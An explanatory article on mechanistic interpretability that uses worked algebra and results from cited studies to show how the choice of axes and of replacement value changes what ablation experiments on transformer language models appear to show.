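# How the choice of basis shapes what ablation experiments show

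## What is an ablation experiment, and where does a basis come into it?

An ablation experiment removes part of a neural network's internal activity during a run and measures how the output changes. Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms networks have learned by examining their internal computations.

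Ablation comes from neuroscience, where it means cutting away part of a brain to determine its function. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) is one of several papers from those years that apply the idea to artificial networks. A lesion study compares behaviour with and without a piece of tissue. If a patient with damage in one place can no longer speak, the damaged tissue probably had something to do with speech. Networks are easier to study this way because the experimenter can remove any part, restore it exactly and try again. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some single units of a small classifier mattered for its overall performance and others only for one class, and that removing two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020)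 describes 1,300 ablations per task on a recurrent network, an older type of language model. Each ablation set a single unit to zero and repeated a grammar test.

A surgeon works on tissue that already has regions, at least roughly, but a network's activity at any point is a vector (a list of numbers), and the experimenter has to decide what counts as one piece of it.

### The parts of a transformer

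Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now common view of this stream as a shared channel. If r is the residual stream, a the attention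 output and m the MLP output, then layer i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

Since everything is a sum, what one block adds remains available to every later block.

Researchers can ablate values at two easily confused places inside the feed-forward block. The block first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a nonlinear function to each number, and then multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the width of the residual stream. In Pythia-1b, an open research model with about a billion parameters, the residual stream has 2,048 entries and the longer list has 8,192. The 8,192 values after the nonlinear function are the MLP activations, and each of them is a neuron. The 2,048 values that leave the block are the MLP output, and each is a weighted sum over all 8,192 neurons. Zeroing one neuron is therefore a different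 operation from zeroing one entry of the MLP output. The terminology varies between papers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, single out the MLP activations, whereas Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use "neuron" for a coordinate of any internal vector.

Attention has the same problem, since a final matrix mixes the heads before their sum joins the residual stream. Huang (2026) found in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that ablating after this matrix instead of before it produced an entirely different list of the five most important heads.

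### One run, step by step

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The verb must agree with "key" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet", so the model has to carry the grammatical number of "key" forward to the last word of the phrase.

The researchers first run the intact model and, for each sentence, subtract the log probability of the wrong verb from that of the correct verb. The average gap is 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the correct verb. Next they pick a component, an attention head in layer 13 called L13 H7, and record its activity at the last word of the phrase as a vector of 256 numbers. They replace this vector with its average over a set of 400 sentence pairs, half of them singular and half plural, so that the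 new value does not indicate which subject the sentence had. The model then computes the rest as usual from the altered value. The gap falls to 1.15, or odds of about 3 to 1, so ablating the head removes (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67 per cent, of the model's preference for the correct verb.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a general definition that covers other ablations too, in which a component's effect is the ablated model's performance minus the intact model's. Performance can be the difference between two answers' scores, as with the verbs, or the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions get worse.

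The average is one of several possible replacement values. Zero ablation replaces the component's value with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a stated dataset. Resample ablation uses the value the component takes on another input, drawn at random from a stated dataset. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a paired input that differs only in the respect under study, such as "The keys to the cabinet". Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that damages the model's output least on average. A counterfactual value still carries some information about the input, because the paired sentence shares most of its words, so Li and Janson class counterfactual ablation as a partial ablation. The choice among these values can change the measured effect several-fold.

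### Needed, or enough?

Ablating a component tests whether the behaviour needs it, while ablating everything else tests whether the component is enough on its own. The two results can differ. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network with two identical mechanisms that works as long as either one does. Removing one of them changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, even though each is sufficient.

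Something close to this happened in their own experiments. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences that first mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A few attention heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, copy the correct name to the output. Ablating all these heads at once lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied the name instead. A reader who had only that number would wrongly conclude that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter in the intact model.

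For this reason researchers usually test sets of components. A circuit is a small set of components that its discoverers claim is enough to produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. To test it, they replaced the other heads' activity with averages but left the feed-forward blocks running. The full model's scores for the two names differed by 3.56, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of that difference.

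Marks and colleagues, and after them Arora and colleagues, put such results on a common scale. Let m(M) be the score of the full model M, for instance the gap between two verbs. Let m(C) be the score with everything outside the circuit C ablated, m(not C) the score with the circuit itself ablated, and m(∅) the score with every component under study ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

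completeness = [m(not C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite its name, completeness is better when it is low, because a low value means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. A circuit that scores 3.3 alone has a faithfulness of (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. If the model without the circuit still scores 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.2.

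Wang and colleagues had defined the same term more strictly, requiring that removing any subset of the circuit should affect the circuit and the full model alike. The later ratio covers only the case where the subset is the whole circuit. Their 26-head circuit passed this test with random subsets but failed with subsets chosen to expose a mismatch. In those cases, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, which is nearly as large as the original score difference.

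It is hard to say what "everything else" should include when the component is a single head, so Yao and colleagues measured "enough" in another way. They gave the model the singular sentence but replaced the activity of L13 H7 with its activity on the plural one. The gap fell from 3.48 to −1.25, about 68 per cent of the way to its value with a real plural subject.

### Where the axes come from

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any circuit ablation: the size of the units, whether to cut units or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or its complement. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. The choice of basis belongs with the size of the units, and researchers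 can easily make it without noticing.

A basis is a set of axes used to describe a vector. The vector (3, 4) has components 3 and 4 along its original axes. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along the vector, its components become 5 and 0. The vector is unchanged, but removing its first component is now a different experiment. To ablate along one axis, the experimenter computes the activation's component along that axis, swaps in the replacement value, and leaves the other components unchanged.

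Yao and colleagues did this inside L13 H7. They trained a search procedure on the sentence pairs to find the direction, within the head's 256 dimensions, that had the most control over the verb. Mean-ablating that direction alone cut the gap by 71 per cent, slightly more than ablating the whole head. Mean-ablating the other 255 dimensions together raised the gap slightly, to 3.64.

Most studies do not search for one direction but adopt a whole set of axes, and five families of them recur.

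Neurons are the individual entries of the MLP activations. The architecture determines their axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and rotating the axes would change the computation. Researchers call a basis with this property privileged.

Residual coordinates are the individual entries of the residual-stream vector. The architecture supplies these axes too, but only as a storage format, so in theory they should be no more meaningful than random directions. In practice, they do differ from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each coordinate separately.

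Fourier components describe how strongly an activation follows sine and cosine waves of various frequencies as the input varies. These axes come from the mathematics of the task. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small transformer learned to do this with a Fourier transform.

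Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a collection of recorded activations varies most, ranked from most variation to least. They are computed from these activations, so a different collection of inputs will generally give different components.

Dictionary features are directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns so that it can rewrite each activation as a sum of only a few of them. There are usually far more features than the activation has entries.

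In symbols, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a learned direction, each f is that direction's strength on the input at hand (mostly zero), b is a constant vector and ε is the error term, the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as the activation had entries, and the error term still held between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. So large a set is not a basis in the mathematician's sense, because the same vector can then have many different decompositions, but the field uses the word anyway.

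When a study finds that a component matters, the result may partly reflect the choice of axes as well as the network itself. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that a way of dividing a network is itself a hypothesis, which experiments can refute. This seems right, but an ordinary ablation study tests components within one division and seldom tests the division itself.

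Even the choice between large and small units can change what an ablation experiment shows. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, once from whole heads and feed-forward blocks and once from single neurons. With the large units and one of their two scoring methods, the components common to most examples of a task typically made up 89 per cent of the circuit for any one example. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. With neurons, the overlap between examples dropped to 4 per cent, but the damage became specific to the task. A researcher who tested only the large units would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about whether a task has its own circuit from one who tested only neurons.

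## Why does the same removal give different answers along different axes?

Ablating part of an activation takes one line of algebra. Let x be the activation vector, and let c be a reference vector that supplies the replacement values, such as zero or an average over a dataset. Let P be the projector onto the subspace that the experimenter wants to remove, which may be one axis or several. A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying inside the subspace and discards the rest. The ablated activation is

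x′ = x − P(x − c).

x′ matches c inside the subspace and x outside it. For a single axis with unit vector u, the subtracted term is (u·(x − c))u.

Suppose that the rest of the network reads x through a fixed vector of weights w, so that the output is w·x. Removing the axis u then lowers the output by

(w·u) × (u·(x − c)),

which is the weight that the readout gives to the axis times the distance between activation and reference along it. In any orthonormal basis (a set of perpendicular axes of unit length), these effects add up to w·(x − c), the effect of removing everything at once. Rotating the axes leaves that total alone but changes each axis's share.

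The shares can change a great deal. With z = x − c, an axis's effect ranges from ½(w·z − |w||z|) to ½(w·z + |w||z|) depending on its direction, where the bars denote length. For w = (1, 1) and z = (1, −1), the total effect is zero and the range is −1 to 1. Along the original axes, removing the first entry lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 1, so the two appear to offset each other. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, neither removal changes the output.

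### Two neurons added together

Experimenters average an ablation's effect over many inputs. With a linear readout and mean ablation, the increases and decreases in the output cancel exactly, so experimenters have to average something like the squared change instead.

A simple model outputs y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two neurons that vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Because both means are 0, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. Removing h₁ leaves h₂ as the output, so the average squared error is the average of h₁², which is 1. Removing h₂ also gives an average squared error of 1.

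Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

In these terms y = √2·u. Removing u eliminates the output, giving a squared error of 2, while removing v leaves it unchanged. A researcher who ablates neurons would call the function distributed over two equally important parts, while one who ablates u and v would call it localised in a single part. Both have measured the same network correctly. If the axes are rotated by an angle θ from the neuron axes towards u and v, the errors are 1 + sin 2θ and 1 − sin 2θ, so a rotation of 15 degrees gives 1.5 and 0.5.

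A linear readout always has a localising direction, w, because directions perpendicular to w have no effect on the output. The search that Yao and colleagues ran inside head L13 H7 should therefore succeed wherever later layers read the head almost linearly. So finding one direction that controls one output is weak evidence that the network keeps a separate variable there. The evidence would be stronger if the same direction also controlled the output on new kinds of sentence.

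When h₁ and h₂ have a nonzero correlation ρ, the errors from removing each one alone no longer add up to the error from removing both. Removing either one alone still gives a squared error of 1, but removing both gives 2(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the joint error is 3, more than the two separate errors combined. At ρ = −0.9 it is only 0.2, so two neurons that each look important contribute almost nothing as a pair. Along the rotated axes, removing u gives an error of 2(1 + ρ) and removing v gives 0, so the separate errors always add up to the joint error. This happens because u and v are uncorrelated here whatever the value of ρ, and with a linear readout the squared errors of uncorrelated components add under mean ablation.

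### Two neurons multiplied together

Networks also multiply. The gated feed-forward blocks in some transformers, for example, multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry. Take y = h₁h₂. In the rotated coordinates the same function is

y = (u² − v²)/2.

The table gives the drop in output on the input h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1, with zero as the replacement value.

| Output | Intact value | Remove h₁ | Remove h₂ | Remove u | Remove v | Remove both |
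|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| h₁h₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

For the sum, the single effects add up to the joint effect in both bases. For the product, removing either neuron reduces the output to zero, so the single effects add up to 6, although the output was only 3. Along u and v, the single effects are 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The effects along u and v add up this way for the output but not for squared error. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, removing u or v alone gives a mean squared error of 0.75, and removing both gives 1.

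Components are additive when their joint effect equals the sum of their single effects, and otherwise they interact. If Δ(A) is the drop from removing A, the size of the interaction is

I = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

I is −3 for the two multiplied neurons and positive for a component with a backup. As the table shows, an interaction can be present in one basis and absent in another. For any function built only from squares and pairwise products, some rotation removes all the interactions. More complicated functions usually have no such rotation, because one that removes the interactions near one input doesn't remove them near another.

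### A known algorithm in two sets of coordinates

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) found a similar dependence in transformers whose algorithm was known in advance. It used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers and labels coordinates of the residual stream with the program's variables. Two of the programs detected an A followed directly by a B, but one stored the answer as a number and the other as a true-or-false value. Running every possible input of a fixed length gave 1,215 token positions to test.

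Erramilli predicted the detector's value from two sets of coordinates. The full set already contained an "AB detected" coordinate, so a weighted sum predicted the value perfectly. The restricted set contained only information available before the program combined the two conditions, such as the identities of the current and previous tokens. With that set, the best weighted sum explained about half of the variance. Adding products of pairs of coordinates made the fit perfect again, and the fitting procedure selected the right product, "previous token is A" times "current token is B".

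We should expect a figure of about one half, because a sum of separate terms, one for each token, can explain at most half of the variance of "A then B" when the two tokens are independent and each is equally likely to be any of three symbols.

To check that the output depended on these coordinates, Erramilli ablated the detector just before the final readout. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. It fell from 1.00 to −0.05 in the numeric program and to −0.51 in the true-or-false program. Writing back a reconstruction of the detector built from separate terms brought the score to only about 0.55, while one with pair terms restored it to 1.00. Erramilli attributes the −0.51 to using zero as the replacement value, because the program has one coordinate for "true" and another for "false", and setting both to zero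 creates a state that never occurs in normal use.

The restricted set lacks a coordinate that the full set contains, so the change from one to the other is not a pure rotation. A researcher would be in a similar position after finding the inputs to a computation but not where the network stores the result. They would see two interacting parts where the full set has a single component.

Experimenters don't have a trained model's program to check against, but they can still measure interactions. Erramilli measured them in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "John gave a drink to". On one sentence template, removing three Name Mover Heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.463, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups together lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the 0.813 sum of the separate effects.

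The largest interaction involved two Negative Name Mover Heads, which reduce the score of a name that earlier heads have copied. Across eight sentence forms, removing these two heads alone raised the preference by 2.270, and removing only the Name Movers lowered it by 0.304. Removing both groups raised it by 0.136, far less than the 1.966 expected from adding the two effects, because the negative heads had little left to suppress. A formula that added the effects of the three groups explained 75 per cent of the variance over unseen combinations of removed heads. Including a term for this interaction raised that to 89 per cent.

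Interactions are not always worth modelling. Erramilli also pushed the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open chat model, along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, one in each of eight layers. An additive formula explained 98.3 per cent of the variance in the model's tendency to refuse, and adding all 28 pairwise products did not detectably improve the fit. The pushes were moderate, however, and a full removal could take the activations further from their normal range.

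### Subtracting a feature or projecting out its direction

When the axes are perpendicular, "removing a component" has one meaning once the replacement value is fixed. Dictionary features generally overlap, so the phrase can refer to two different operations.

Take two feature directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and suppose that both features are active with strength 1. The activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first feature subtracts its own contribution, f₁d₁, and leaves (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out its direction subtracts everything that lies along d₁, whatever its origin, and leaves (0, 0.8). The results differ by 0.6, the part of the second feature that happens to lie along d₁. In general, projecting out dᵢ removes

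fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(dⱼ·dᵢ), summed over all other features j,

plus whatever the dictionary's constant vector and error term have along that direction.

Projection can therefore change the output on inputs where the feature is not active. If only the second feature is on, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first feature then changes nothing, but projecting out its direction, d₁, removes 0.6. Conversely, zeroing the first feature in the original example still leaves 0.6 for a later layer that reads along d₁.

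The effects of the two operations also add up differently. Let the readout be w = (1, 0), so the intact output is 1.6. Zeroing the features one at a time lowers the output by 1 and by 0.6, which add up to 1.6. Projecting out the two directions one at a time lowers it by 1.6 and by 0.96, for a total of 2.56, because the overlap between the directions counts twice.

Zeroing has a weakness when the dictionary holds more directions than the space has dimensions: its effect depends on how the activation is decomposed. With a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), the activation (1.6, 0.8) can be written as either d₁ + d₂ or 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. Zeroing the first feature lowers the output by 1 under the first description and by 1.6 under the second. The activation alone doesn't determine which description is right. A sparse autoencoder selects one by computing a particular set of strengths, so the measured effect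 depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Projection depends only on the direction. It is the natural choice for testing whether later layers use anything along that direction, while zeroing is better suited to measuring what one feature contributes.

### Which axes does the architecture single out?

If each set of axes gives a different answer, a researcher needs a reason to prefer one. The usual reason is that a basis is privileged, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) defined as some aspect of the architecture encouraging features to align with the axes. Among a transformer's activations, they counted only the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis.

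Rotation fails for MLP activations because applying the nonlinear function in rotated axes gives a different result. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The 45-degree change of axes used above turns (1, −1) into u = 0 and v = √2. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). No adjustment to the surrounding weights can therefore turn u and v into the network's neurons. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to store models at lower numerical precision, has the same problem. The reverse rotation can be merged into the down-projection, but the rotation itself has to remain as an extra step whenever the model runs. Reordering the neurons is harmless, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes in a proof about disguising a model's activations.

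An experimenter can still rotate MLP activations, ablate along a rotated axis and rotate back. The measurement is valid, although the architecture does not process the removed component separately.

The residual stream is different. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a rotation of it can disappear into the weights. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that its transpose Qᵀ undoes it:

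1. Rotate the token vectors that enter the stream, so that it starts as Qr instead of r.
2. Replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. The block receives WQᵀQr = Wr, exactly as before.
3. Replace each matrix V that writes to the stream with QV, and rotate any constant added with it. Every addition then happens in the rotated coordinates.
4. Treat the final matrix, which produces the logits, like the other readers.

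The rotated network gives the same output as the original on every input. *ARO* (2026) points out that this works only if the token vectors, all the layers and the output matrix share one rotation, because every block adds to the same stream. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to a trained model with a suitably simplified normalisation step. The loss changed much less than it did when the model was retrained from a different random start.

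Two networks that behave identically but differ by a rotation of the residual stream can give different results when an experimenter zeroes coordinate 5 of the stream. Zeroing it in the rotated network is the same as removing some arbitrary direction in the original. The measured effect therefore depends on the particular weights, and the network's behaviour and architecture are not enough to determine it. A direction computed from activations or weights, such as a principal component or the readout direction for a word, rotates with the stream, so removing it has the same effect in both networks.

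### Normalisation, and how much freedom remains

The proof assumes that nothing between the blocks depends on the coordinates, and normalisation can break this. Transformers rescale the residual vector before it enters a block. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by its own learned gain and adds a learned constant. Dividing by a single number commutes with rotation, but subtracting the average does not, because it singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Multiplying by the gains does not commute with rotation either, unless they are all equal.

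Both exceptions usually have a remedy. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, and move the gains into the matrices that read from it, without changing the model's output. The remaining normalisation is RMSNorm, which only divides by the vector's overall size, so the rotation argument applies again. The remedy fails if a model normalises a block's output after the block's last matrix, because there is then no matrix between the gains and the stream to absorb them.

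In 2023, Elhage and colleagues described the freedom to change basis as covering any invertible linear transformation, including stretches. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this is too broad. RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere. A stretch turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the next normalisation rescales different points by different factors, which no later matrix can undo. The only allowed transformations are therefore rotations (including reflections) and changes of overall scale. These keep perpendicular directions in the stream perpendicular, so "remove this direction and leave the perpendicular ones alone" means the same thing in every equivalent version of the network.

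Attention heads fall between the two cases. The vectors that a head copies from one position to another can rotate freely, because the head only takes weighted averages of them before applying its output matrix. The vectors it compares to set those weights can rotate less freely in models with rotary position encoding, a common method that marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates. *GaugeQuant* finds that only separate rotations within each pair leave such a model unchanged.

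### A privileged axis need not be a meaningful one

The symmetry argument identifies the axes that no equivalent rewriting of the network can rotate away. This is a reason to expect that neurons are worth testing, but it does not show that each neuron represents one thing. In the example y = h₁ + h₂, both neurons lie on privileged axes, but the output depends only on their sum, so the direction the computation uses lies between the two axes.

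Experience with language models has been mixed too. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues expected the nonlinear function to line features up with neurons, but they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons. The main exceptions lay about 5 per cent of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a common explanation, that neurons are often polysemantic, with one neuron responding to several unrelated meanings. Geiger and colleagues observe that, in the simplest case, a rotation would separate these meanings. Ablating a polysemantic neuron removes part of each meaning, so the damage may look like evidence for whichever one the experimenter chose to test.

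A space can be meaningful without a privileged basis. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, notes that the output matrix reads the residual stream along one direction for each word or word piece, so those directions matter even where the coordinates are arbitrary. Training with Adam can also make individual coordinates special when the architecture does not. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports no such effect in a small model trained with plain gradient descent. Oskin also compared two models that differed only in the random seed used for training. After he aligned their output directions, their middle-layer directions for the same concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be.

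## What should be put in place of the removed value?

In the formula x′ = x − P(x − c), the choice of axes determines P, which selects the part of the activation to remove. The reference vector c determines what replaces it, and changing c can change how the components rank even when the axes stay the same.

Let a(x) be a component's value on the input x. Researchers use five main replacement values:

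| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[a(X′)], the average over inputs X′ from a stated dataset |
| Resample | a(X′) for one input X′, drawn independently of x |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is the altered partner of x |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that compares the two. Li and Janson measure damage against the intact model's own predictions instead of the correct answers, so an ablation that corrects a mistake counts as damage too.

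### Two components that trade places

Suppose that the output simply equals the component's value, and that this value has mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared errors are then:

- zero ablation: μ² + σ²
- mean ablation: σ²
- resample ablation: 2σ²

Replacing a value that has mean μ and variance σ² with a constant k gives a mean squared error of σ² + (μ − k)². Zero ablation sets k = 0, so its error is μ² + σ². Mean ablation sets k = μ, which gives the smallest error possible for a constant, σ², so optimal ablation coincides with mean ablation in this case. Resample ablation replaces the value with an independent draw from the same distribution, so the means cancel and the two variances add, giving an error of 2σ².

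Now compare two components under the three methods:

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (μ = 3, σ = 0.5) | 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B (μ = 0, σ = 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Zero ablation makes A look more than twice as important as B, but mean ablation makes B look 16 times as important as A. In *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) write a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The rankings differ because A is nearly all average and B is all deviation. Researchers should count A's constant 3 if they want to know whether the network can run without a component, but not if they want to know where the network keeps information about the input.

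The error under counterfactual ablation depends on how the sentences are paired. If the paired value has the same mean and variance σ² as the original and a correlation of r with it, the squared error averages 2σ²(1 − r). The error is therefore small when the partner sentence barely changes the component's value and large when it reverses it. If a component is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, swapping in the opposite value gives a squared error of 4, compared with 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling.

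### The case for and against each value

Zero ablation needs no dataset and is easy to interpret, because the component contributes nothing. The usual objection is that the network may never produce a zero there. Component A stays near 3, so the later layers never received a 0 in its place during training, and some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main experiments but acknowledge that zero is not inherently a neutral state for a component.

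A mean usually lies closer to the values that the network produces, though it can be atypical too. The singular-or-plural component above averages 0, a value it never takes. A mean also keeps whatever is constant across the dataset, so the choice of dataset affects what the experiment tests. To study how a model completes "John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences that mention three unrelated names. Such an average no longer indicates which name is correct, but it can still indicate that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that mean ablation suits researchers who want to know how the model picks the name, while zero ablation suits those who also want to find the mechanism that makes it output a name at all.

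Resampling uses only values that the component has produced on other inputs. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, uses resampling to test a hypothesis about which inputs a component should treat alike. The experimenter replaces the component's value on one input with its value on another that it should treat the same way. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance should hardly change. Chan and colleagues preferred resampled values to zeros and means because resampling keeps each activation within its observed range. The strict form of the method separates every path from input to output. Miller and colleagues consider this often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

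Resampling introduces false information because the replacement is a real value from the wrong input. If a component encodes a name, the later layers receive a name from some other sentence and may use it. This is why the error in the linear example is 2σ² rather than σ².

Counterfactual pairs keep most of the sentence fixed, so the new value fits its surroundings better. Two guides from 2024, one by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda and the other by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, recommended them. Zhang and Nanda also warned that zeros, and random noise added to the input, can push a model far from its normal activations. Li and Janson raise two objections to counterfactuals, apart from the information that leaks in through the shared words. First, somebody has to design the pairs, which usually need to match at all but a few token positions, and for broad behaviours there may be no suitable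 pairs. Second, deciding what counts as a "neutral" partner takes judgement that differs from task to task.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the values of the untouched components, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

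Suppose a component takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the next layer squares it. The output is always 1, so the next layer uses no information about the input from this component. Resampling replaces the value with +1 or −1, which leaves the output at 1. Mean ablation and zero ablation both replace it with 0, which changes the output to 0 and gives a squared error of 1. This error comes entirely from spoofing rather than lost information.

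Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input, which covers zero, mean and resample ablation as well as their own. They prove that no total ablation does less damage than the optimal one:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at the constant a.
2. A total ablation writes some value A, possibly random. Because A is independent of the input, the average loss given A = a is exactly g(a), and the overall loss is the average of g(A).
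3. By definition a* minimises g, so g(A) is never below g(a*), and neither is its average.

The constant a* carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. So when another total ablation does more damage than a*, Li and Janson attribute all of the difference to spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value depends on the input.

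They then measured the extra damage in GPT-2 small. They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block separately on the task of completing the sentence with the right name. To make the counterfactual sentences, they replaced the original names with random new ones.

| Compared with | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
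|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing caused about eight-ninths of the damage under zero ablation and two-thirds of that under mean ablation. The mean and optimal gaps would have been equal with the linear readout and squared error of the simple example, so a real network behaves very differently. The correlations matter more for ranking components. Zero ablation ranked them in a noticeably different order from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation came closest to the counterfactual order without needing any pairs.

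One drawback of this method is that no formula gives a*, so the experimenter has to search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Some spoofing can remain, because every possible value may convey some information to the later layers. The method also settles the dispute between A and B by definition. It can supply the constant 3 itself, so A looks unimportant, and a researcher who regards that constant as part of A's job will not accept the result. The lowest damage can also understate a component's role if other components make up for its absence.

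### One circuit, many scores

Differences of this kind appear in whole circuits as well as single components. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the names task originally scored 87 per cent, and Miller and colleagues retested it. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit prefers the correct name by a wider margin than the full model does, and a score below zero means that it prefers the wrong name.

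They first cut individual connections instead of whole heads, so that one component received an altered value while others still received the true one. This is arguably the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections. The scores rose substantially. When they also followed the token positions that the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100 per cent.

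Replacing means with resampled values lowered the scores. The difference was statistically significant for ablating whole heads but not for ablating connections. Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave the circuit a negative score. If Wang and colleagues had seen a negative score, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have chosen a different one.

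The score also depended on how the averages were computed. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the researchers calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. The percentages for single sentences ranged widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. Such outliers are to be expected, because the denominator is close to zero when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability. The 87 per cent average includes many sentences on which the circuit does not match the model.

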